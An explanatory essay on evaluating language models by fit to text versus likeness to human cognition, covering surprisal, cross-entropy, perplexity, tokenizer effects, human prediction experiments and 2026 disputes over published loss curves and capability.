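# Should language models be judged first by their fit to text or by their likeness to human cognition?

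## What are the two ways of judging a language model?

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to strings of text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this by predicting one small piece of text at a time, and they write the same way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces the first statistical work on language to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 tried out ways of predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it.

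Researchers can judge a language model by its fit to text or by its fit to human data. A model fits text well if it gives high probability to text that was not in its training data. To test fit to human data, researchers compare the model's probabilities with measurements of people, such as how long readers look at each word or which sentences speakers accept as possible in their language. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, in which case researchers have to decide which test should come first.

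### What the model computes

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. In Millière's example, GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The full list of tokens usually has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo's (2026) guide for researchers.

Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token on the list. In Barolo's illustration, a model might follow "The study found that" with 8% for "participants", 6% for "women", 5% for "men" and 3% for "students", with the rest spread over thousands of others. A program writes text by picking one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The rule for picking is separate from the model. Always picking the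 most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems pick with some randomness. A researcher who wants to score the model can read the probabilities directly, without generating any text.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of a whole string:

p(string) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(end | all the tokens)

where the bar means "given". The products get tiny very quickly, so people work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

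surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a word consists of several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals.

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example sentence scored with the multilingual model mGPT. The probabilities in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures, assuming those are in bits.

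| Word | Surprisal | Probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The | 21.75 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| soup | 17.99 | 1 in 260,000 |
| was | 6.77 | 1 in 110 |
| seasoned | 13.66 | 1 in 13,000 |
| with | 2.89 | 1 in 7 |
| salt | 2.96 | 1 in 8 |
| coriander (in place of "salt") | 8.58 | 1 in 380 |

The probability of the first word looks far too low for English, presumably because mGPT covers many languages and nothing before "The" indicates which one is coming. By the end of the sentence, the context has greatly narrowed the likely words, and the model gives "salt" about 49 times the probability of "coriander".

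Both ways of judging a model can use surprisal. Its average over a long text is cross-entropy, the standard score for fit to text. Researchers can also treat each word's surprisal as a prediction of how long people will spend reading it, and check it against measured reading times.

### From base model to assistant

At the start of training, a model predicts no better than chance. The training program shows it a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which only continues text, even when that text is a question.

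This has odd consequences. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers, set out on purpose so that the author can explain the mistake. A base model that follows "Answer:" with a wrong option, and then with an account of why it is wrong, has continued the text perfectly well. (They found passages of deliberate bad reasoning in a real training corpus, including one on a common mistake with supply and demand.)

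Developers turn a base model into a post-trained one by training it further. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual steps. First, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. It still learns to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count toward the objective. Then it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Recently, developers have also begun rewarding the model for success on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests.

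Each of these steps moves the model's probabilities away from the text it first learned from. Hopton and colleagues note that this makes it harder to interpret a post-trained model's probabilities as estimates of how often things occur in a corpus. A poor fit to ordinary text is therefore a fault in a base model, but in a post-trained model it may be what the developer intended.

### Two distributions

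Hopton and colleagues distinguish two things that a language model's probabilities might estimate. On what they call the frequentist view, the probabilities estimate the corpus distribution, which is the probability distribution that generated a collection of texts. On the cognitive view, the probabilities estimate the human distribution, which is a person's expectations about language.

These two distributions may differ, even though people wrote the corpus. A training corpus mixes encyclopedia articles, forum posts and books by millions of people, many of whom revised their sentences repeatedly before publishing. It is also several orders of magnitude larger than anything one person hears or reads in a lifetime. And because readers have limited memory, the human distribution may depend on less of the preceding text than a model's does. In the extreme case, it would depend only on how common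 each word is, which would change the probabilities a lot. "Coriander" has a probability of about one in a million based on a standard database of word frequencies, but one in 380 when mGPT is given the preceding text about the soup.

Only the corpus distribution can be sampled directly. Nobody can write it down, but every sentence in the corpus is a draw from it. A researcher can hold back some of the text, train a model on the rest and see what probability the model gives to the part held back. If that sample is too small, there is usually more text to be had. (The tidy version of the statistics assumes independent draws, and web pages that copy one another are hardly that.)

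No similar method works for the human distribution. Researchers can measure how long a reader's eyes rest on "coriander", but they need a theory to convert that time into a probability. The usual one is surprisal theory, which holds that the difficulty of processing a word is related to its surprisal. If the model's surprisals fail to predict reading times, either the model or the theory could be wrong. Asking volunteers to finish "The soup was seasoned with" is more direct. But if one person in 380 would write "coriander", measuring that probability with any precision would take thousands of volunteers. What people write when asked to fill a gap may also differ from what they expect while reading.

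Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, commonly use a model trained on a corpus as a stand-in for the human distribution because they have nothing better. This makes the two views easy to confuse, since both may involve the same model and the same surprisals, but the views differ over what counts as an error.

This problem arose with word counts before large language models existed. Psychologists need to know how common words are, and the obvious way to find out is to count them in the largest and cleanest corpus available. They have also tested frequency lists by how well they predict the speed at which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Hopton and colleagues recount that lists made from internet text or from film and television subtitles seem to do better on this test than lists made from edited publications. A subtitle list could well be a better estimate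 of what readers expect, even though it is a worse estimate of published English.

### What speakers know and what they do

In linguistics, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". In recorded speech, speakers often make false starts or change plan mid-sentence. They still know the grammar, much as someone who makes a mistake adding up a bill still knows arithmetic. For Chomsky, the task of linguistics is to infer from such data the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

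The human distribution, like the corpus, reflects performance rather than competence. Reading times are performance, and so is a speaker's judgment of a sentence, which can go wrong through tiredness or a lapse of memory. Hopton and colleagues treat both of their views as views about performance, since they ask which distribution a model of performance should approximate. Competence, as Chomsky describes it, is a system of rules, and neither standard measures it directly. A linguist who cares about competence has to argue from one kind of performance data or the other.

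It is also not obvious which models are good models of performance. Millière observes that larger models such as GPT-4 predict the next word better than smaller ones and rarely make grammatical mistakes. People make many, so a model with worse grammar might be a better model of what speakers do.

Some researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to the models themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. "Competence without performance" is a useful shorthand for this, but the parallel with humans is loose. Millière argues that a human lapse usually has a temporary cause, which an experimenter can remove, whereas a poor method of reading out a model's answer is a flaw in the test.

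### Three senses of "primary"

People who argue over which comparison is primary may mean different things by the word. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) wants models judged first by their fit to text. He writes within a few lines that comparison with people should not be the "primary" benchmark, that it must come "after" the evaluation on text, and that his text-based framework supplies "a necessary baseline". The first claim is about which score should decide the matter when the two conflict, the second is about which test to run first, and the third is about whether one score makes sense without the other.

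Suppose a psychologist needs a model to predict how long readers will spend on each word of a new set of stories, and she has two candidates. She first scores both on held-out text, because this takes little effort and will expose a broken model. Both pass, and the first does clearly better. She then compares them on existing reading data, where the second does better, and she picks the second. She tested the models on text first but gave more weight to the human data, and these choices are consistent.

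If both models had predicted reading times badly, the text scores would have helped her work out why. Failure by a model that predicts text poorly may only show that the model is poor, while failure by one that predicts text well casts some doubt on the link between surprisal and reading. She could accept this claim about interpretation and still give the text score no weight in her final choice. An argument that establishes one kind of priority therefore does not settle the other two.

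### Success at tasks

Most commercial evaluation measures how well a model completes tasks, rather than its fit to text or its likeness to human cognition. Task success is therefore a third candidate for the standard to apply first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how that company ranks models. Version 5.0.1 of its index combines nine evaluations, whose tasks include changing code in open-source projects, automating office workflows and answering questions about long documents. Most of the scores come from test suites, answer keys and grading rubrics. None of the nine evaluations measures how well a model predicts text or how closely it resembles a person.

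Developers present their products in the same terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations, solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

Judging post-trained models by correctness has a principled justification as well as a commercial one. Chan and colleagues hold that a measure should reflect what a model was trained to do. Post-training is meant to produce successful responses, so correctness is a fair test of a post-trained model, whereas a base model gets things right only as a by-product of predicting plausible text.

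These evaluations do involve people, but as a baseline to beat or as judges of the answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, plots many results against a "human baseline", on a scale where 105% means that the model did 5% better than people. A model scores higher on that scale by outperforming people, and one that reproduced human answers faithfully, mistakes included, would score 100%. The survey also reports the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. Those votes record which answer people liked, and people may well prefer an answer that no person would have written.

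## How is fit to text measured?

The usual score for fit to text is cross-entropy, the average surprisal that a model assigns to text it did not train on. Developers often call it the loss, and a lower loss means a better fit. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because the writer could nearly always have chosen a different word.

### Cross-entropy, divergence and perplexity

Suppose only three words can follow "The soup was seasoned with", and a model swaps the probabilities of "salt" and "thyme".

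| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Surprisal at the true probability | Surprisal under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| pepper | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| thyme | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The model's cross-entropy is its surprisal at each word, weighted by how often that word really occurs:

0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits

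A model with the true probabilities would average

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

This lower figure is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word really is. The remaining 0.25 bits come from the model's errors. Statisticians call this excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text.

The same split holds for any true distribution p and model distribution q. Since log q(x) = log p(x) − log [p(x)/q(x)],

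cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

= −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

= entropy + divergence

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and adding up over all x shows that Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. The first sum is the divergence with its sign reversed, in natural logarithms, which only change the unit. So no model can have a cross-entropy below the entropy, and only a model identical to p can reach it. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, call a score with this property "strictly proper", a term from statistics.

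In practice nobody knows p, but a model's average surprisal on held-out text estimates the cross-entropy. This doesn't reveal the entropy, so nobody can say how much of a 3-bit loss comes from the model's divergence from p. That makes the loss a poor absolute measure of fit, but it is still good for ranking models. The entropy is the same for every model scored on the same text, so if one model's loss is 0.1 bits lower than another's, its divergence is 0.1 bits lower too.

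Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. In the example it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. That's a bad result, because there are only three words. A model that gave each word a probability of one third would have a perplexity of exactly 3, and a perfect model would have about 2.8.

Perplexity and cross-entropy always rank models in the same order. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats them as equivalent, and also treats predicting text as equivalent to compressing it. A program can use a model's probabilities to encode text, giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The cross-entropy is then roughly the number of bits the program needs per token.

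### Tokenizers and bits per byte

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so their perplexities cannot be compared directly. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2^−80, which is a total surprisal of 80 bits. One tokenizer cuts the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The first model then averages 4 bits per token, a perplexity of 16, and the second averages 3.2 bits, a perplexity of about 9. The second model looks much better, although both gave the passage the same probability.

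This happens with real models as well. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Models with smaller vocabularies ranked better on perplexity, regardless of language. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits text into more tokens, so the same total surprisal gives a lower average per token.

The usual fix is to divide by the number of bytes. A byte is a unit computers use to store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. As *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out, the number of bytes depends only on the raw text, so it is the same for every tokenizer.

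bits per byte = total surprisal in bits ÷ number of bytes = (tokens ÷ bytes) × bits per token

If the passage above is 100 bytes long, both models score 0.8 bits per byte, as they should.

Bits per byte works only within one language. *Apples to Apples?* gives the example of Khmer, whose characters typically take three bytes each. If two models give equal probability to a Khmer sentence and its English translation, the Khmer model will tend to have the lower score because its sentence has more bytes. For comparisons across languages, the paper recommends comparing the total surprisal of sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by anything.

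Schaeffer and Koyejo show that even within one language, bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers. They scored untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, the score was best for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse for smaller or larger ones. The scores differ because developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from strings that are common in real text. Common text therefore becomes a few long tokens, and even a model that treats all tokens alike gives it more probability than gibberish.

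They also prove that a score cannot always have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, two models that assign the same probability as each other to every text score the same, and untrained models tie. No score has all three if the untrained models make different predictions, as they usually do. Bits per byte lets untrained models score differently. That seems the right compromise for measuring fit to text, since the tokenizer helps determine the probability of each string, and a head start from a good tokenizer is a real difference in fit. A researcher who wants to know how much a network learned in training should subtract its untrained score.

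### Choosing the held-out text

Loss is a poor measure of fit if the model has already seen the test data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, define contamination as evaluation data entering a model's training, which can inflate its scores. Even a small amount of contamination can look like an ordinary improvement. If a model averages 3 bits per token on new text but has memorized 5% of the test set, so that its surprisal there is close to zero, its loss comes out at about 2.85 bits. Web pages get copied and quoted, so holding back one copy of a page doesn't guarantee that the model has never seen the text. Outsiders have trouble checking for contamination when a developer doesn't disclose the training corpus.

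One check for overfitting is to compare a model's scores on its training text with its scores on held-out text from the same source. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, made this comparison for three models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. GPT-J, the largest, had a perplexity of 9.6 on training passages and 12.5 on held-out ones. The held-out figure had a margin of error of 4.4, even with 1,024 passages, so perplexity alone could hardly show whether the model had overfitted. The token GPT-J ranked most likely was correct 58% of the time on both sets. They concluded that significant overfitting was very unlikely.

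Another safeguard is to test on text written after the training data ends, which is less likely to have leaked into training than older text. But some of the text published since late 2022 comes from chatbots, so it has become harder to be sure that new test text was written by humans.

A model's cross-entropy also depends on the collection of text used to measure it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 were measured on the company's own code. Those losses may not reflect how well the same models predict novels. Many researchers use a mixture of texts. *Byte Language Models* (2026) scores models on 18,523 documents that include books, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and computer code. Researchers choose the proportions of such a mixture, and different proportions could reverse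 the ranking of closely matched models.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for fit to text, covers 546 domains of English and code and sets guidelines for removing leaked test text from training data. It recommends using perplexity to find out what a model has learned from text, not to decide what it should learn. This modest role fits the mathematics, since a low divergence means that a model matches the collection of text, regardless of the collection's quality.

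### What a low average can hide

Cross-entropy weights every token equally, so errors on rare forms barely affect it. Suppose an unusual verb form occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in a million there when its true probability is 1 in 10. Its surprisal is 16.6 bits too high at that token, but this adds less than 0.0002 bits per token to the average over the whole text. A linguist who wants to know whether the model has learned the form has to look at it separately. *Paloma* partly does this by reporting average likelihoods for individual strings in the vocabulary.

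Some older test sets hid the problem. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) found that word frequencies in WikiText-2, then a common benchmark, dropped unnaturally among the rarest words because its makers had replaced rare words with a placeholder. A model could score well on this benchmark without being able to predict any of the replaced words.

The same paper describes a different fault that a good average can hide. Words in real text come in clusters, since an article that mentions volcanoes once will probably mention them again. The paper measures this clustering with Taylor's law, which relates how much a word's count varies between stretches of text to how common the word is. One change to a model's output layer improved perplexity on WikiText-2, but by this measure it probably made the model's long-range memory worse.

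### Scoring the text that models write

Cross-entropy is also insensitive to a fault that any reader would notice at once. If a perfect model is altered so that one in ten of the documents it generates is gibberish, it still gives every human-written document at least 90% of the probability it gave before. The surprisal of a whole document, perhaps a thousand tokens long, therefore rises by at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The rise is so small because cross-entropy is an average over text that people wrote, which doesn't include the gibberish. To find this kind of fault, researchers have to generate text from the model and examine it.

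In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) used models trained on English Wikipedia. They generated a million texts for each combination of model and rule for picking tokens, and compared them with a million held-out Wikipedia texts. The comparison covered large-scale regularities such as how word frequency falls with rank (Zipf's law), how the number of distinct words grows with text length, how long the texts are, and what share of a text consists of function words like "that". For most of these, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves for the two sets of text, which is 0 if the curves coincide and at most 1.

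Their results on Zipf's law show why it is better to compare generated text with real text than with an ideal curve. Real Wikipedia text was 0.148 away from the best-fitting Zipf curve. The sample closest to such a curve, at 0.119, came from a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. Its words were chosen by beam sampling, which keeps several candidate texts going and favors the more probable ones. This sample was also the worst text in the study. Its distance from Wikipedia's real word frequencies was 0.251, compared with 0.004 for a transformer (the design behind today's models) sampled at random. Even random typing roughly follows Zipf's law, according to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025), so passing that test proves little.

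Perplexity and the generated-text measures sometimes ranked the models differently. The transformer had a better test perplexity (23.5) than the LSTM, an older design (49.3). But with random sampling, the LSTM matched Wikipedia more closely on text length, function words and symbols. The rule for picking tokens mattered at least as much as the model. Beam sampling raised the neural models' distance on text length from under 0.06 to about 0.5. Unlike cross-entropy, a score on generated text therefore depends on the picking rule as well as the model.

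These tests treat Wikipedia as one kind of writing. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared models with people one register at a time. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news reporting or casual conversation. The human texts were recorded conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news, all from before the release of ChatGPT. For each text, the researchers wrote a prompt that described the situation and topic without quoting it, and had seven post-trained open models write their own versions. They then counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in every text, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from verbs or adjectives.

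To compare two sets of texts, they used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity between any two texts, which is 1 if their feature counts are identical and falls towards 0 as the counts move apart. Then

distance² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

With enough texts, this comes to zero only if both sets have the same distribution of features. Two random samples of human texts also differ a little, so Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew pairs of 600-text human samples to see how large the distance gets by chance. In every register, the squared distance rarely exceeded about 0.0025.

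Every model was further from the human texts than that, in all five registers. The order of the models changed with the register. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Larger models were not reliably closer. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped a little, but never enough to bring a model within the human range. All the models used longer words than people did, and in every register except conversation their texts tended to vary less than people's did.

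The models were furthest from the human baseline in conversation, and part of that gap may come from the task. The people in the recordings were talking to each other, while the models were writing a script of people talking. A novelist given the same instructions might also have missed the baseline. The method also doesn't measure quality, as Nieth and colleagues acknowledge, since a text can have typical features and still be false or dull.

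### What post-training does to the score

All seven of those models were post-trained, which probably explains some of the distance. The goals of post-training don't require a model to keep alternative phrasings at their natural frequency. If two phrasings are equally common in the corpus, a model that matches the corpus gives each a probability of 50%, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. If raters slightly prefer one and post-training moves the split to 95% and 5%, the cross-entropy on the corpus rises to 2.2 bits, even though both phrasings are fine and the model now produces the preferred one more often.

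*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this narrowing. When asked to invent a character, many models use the name "Elara Voss" far more often than one would expect, although the name didn't appear in public records or published text before 2023. Its frequency therefore can't have come from older human writing, though newer training corpora presumably contain it because text generated by models has spread it on the web. The paper also cites research that attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning, the first step of post-training.

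Nieth and colleagues found that Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on over 10 million, in every register but conversation. This evidence about the effect of tuning is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data. An earlier experiment by Reinhart and others, which Nieth and colleagues cite, is a better test because it compared base and tuned versions of Llama. The base version was much closer to human text.

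A rise in loss after post-training can therefore reflect both real forgetting and changes the developer wanted. Developers who report loss generally do so for the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of raw pretrained models that doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

### How well do people predict the next token?

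People can also be tested on how well they predict text. Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where 60 players read random web text, guessed each next token, and saw the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model even by 2022 standards, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

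The game was somewhat unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, but the models stayed ahead. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the separate worry that models may win by storing more general knowledge than any person has. That would explain some of the result, but it's hardly a flaw in the test, because knowing which surname follows a minor politician's first name is part of predicting web text.

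Guessing the top token is still not what models train to do, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token. But a person can say how much likelier one token is than another, and those ratios are enough. If h(y) is a person's probability for the true token y, then

h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ [h(x) ÷ h(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens x, because the probabilities h(x) add up to 1. Asking about every token would take far too long, so they drew likely alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million adjustable numbers, and weighted the answers to correct for that choice. On each round, a player saw a passage and two candidate tokens, and picked one of 11 levels of confidence between 1% and 99%.

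People had worse perplexity than GPT-2 small. The exact figure means little because there were only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and overconfidence leads to a terrible perplexity even when the guesses are sensible. The sampling method, however, tends to make everyone's perplexity look too low, which would have made the players look better than they were. The direction of the result has held up, and Oh and Linzen (2026) write that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can.

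One objection is that people are still better models of text than GPT-2. The corpus distribution is roughly the distribution of what people write, so an article by a competent person is a typical draw from it, while an article by GPT-2 soon turns into something nobody would have written. On this view, guessing one token at a time doesn't show people's advantage because most tokens can be predicted without following the argument.

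Shlegeris and colleagues reply that writing and predicting are different tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to spread probability over all the plausible ones. A person who writes excellent film reviews may have very little idea what comes next in a Norwegian football report or a configuration file, and a good score on the corpus requires predicting all of these. The objection also comes close to making people win by definition, because if the target is whatever people write, no model can do better than people as a group.

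Both sides are partly right, because divergence depends on which distribution supplies the text. Cross-entropy measures how probable human text is under the model, while the objection is about how probable the model's text is among people. The model that writes gibberish one time in ten does almost perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second, and a single human writer would do roughly the reverse.

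The second measure can't be computed because it requires the true probability of a new article, which nobody can calculate. The closest substitute is to compare samples, as Nieth and colleagues did, and by that comparison the models of 2026 still differ from people. But their human baseline pools many writers, and one person writing all 600 news stories might well fall outside the human range too.

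## Does a better fit to text mean a more capable model?

A model that fits text better than another is usually better at tasks too, if the two had similar post-training. The link is much weaker when their post-training differs, and a better fit can then accompany worse performance. This became a public dispute in late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published the kind of losses that developers normally keep secret.

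### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that the techniques that seem to give modern AI its separate skills mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor (or, equivalently, a compressor) on a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction should indicate progress in most other things.

Code shows why prediction might require ability. Suppose a program contains a function that adds up a list of prices and takes off 10%. A later test runs the function on the prices 20 and 30 and compares the result with a number. A model that has learned only what code usually looks like will spread its probability for that number over many values. To put most of the probability on 45, a model has to calculate the discounted total. But tokens like this are rare, and a model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting indentation and variable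 names. A small fall in loss could therefore come with a large gain in reasoning or with none.

Pretraining on text, which produces the base model, is also only the first step toward a capable model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a task.

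Pachocki wants developers to compare their perplexities and use them in shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarizes the plan, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists four advantages of using loss. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards success.

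The warning would be vague, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A lab might correctly forecast the loss of its next model and still not know what the model will be able to do. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has linked loss to one fairly general ability, finding that models with lower losses can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning first.

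### The losses OpenAI published

OpenAI scored 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on one held-out sample of its own code. The table gives some of the results, as 机器之心 reports them. The losses use natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The last column gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

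| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | not known |

Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

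The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR now puts it between four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. For example, recent models may train with more focus on code, which could make their losses improve faster on code than on other text. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer's tokens are longer, the switch would have raised the loss per token, hiding some improvement in 2024 and making the early trend look too flat. It wouldn't explain the sharp fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed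 tokenizers again.

Even if the break is real, it may not be the start of a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticizes METR's analysis for leaving out a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power that had built up. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

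Anthropic's losses give some support to this. Anthropic measured them on different text, so they can be compared with OpenAI's in trend but not in level. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. By this crude calculation from endpoints, the rate of decline roughly doubled, far short of a sevenfold increase. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the change less clear at Anthropic, and that METR says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

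### Equal losses, unequal abilities

The first three rows of the table are the simplest evidence against inferring capability from loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002, presumably because the models were built on the same base model or very similar ones. The main difference is that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. GPT-4.5, which doesn't work through problems this way, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

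Three Claude models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in their public one. This could distort comparisons between the two companies, but it doesn't affect these comparisons within each company.)

Loss is still some evidence of capability. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither is a reasoning model, so here the better predictor was also the more capable model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually sets a floor under its abilities but no ceiling. The floor presumably holds only with competent post-training, since base models can fail tests over format alone. To show why there is no ceiling, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026)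 gives the extreme example of a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, even though its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z.

Loss and measured capability have also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, notes that the best scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models drove this acceleration while their loss was nearly flat. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration.

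METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note on December 5, 2026, which Techkoll describes. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses long reasoning better can improve on benchmarks even if its base model hardly changes, and both indices let models write at length. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and more from pretraining in 2026, capability could have improved steadily while the loss did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

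One test would be to limit how much models may write and see whether their scores then follow the loss more closely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a roughly similar comparison. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This fits the idea that much of the 2024 acceleration depended on how much work models were allowed to do on each task. The evidence is weak, though, because the benchmark restricts attempts and tools rather than the length of the reasoning, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions.

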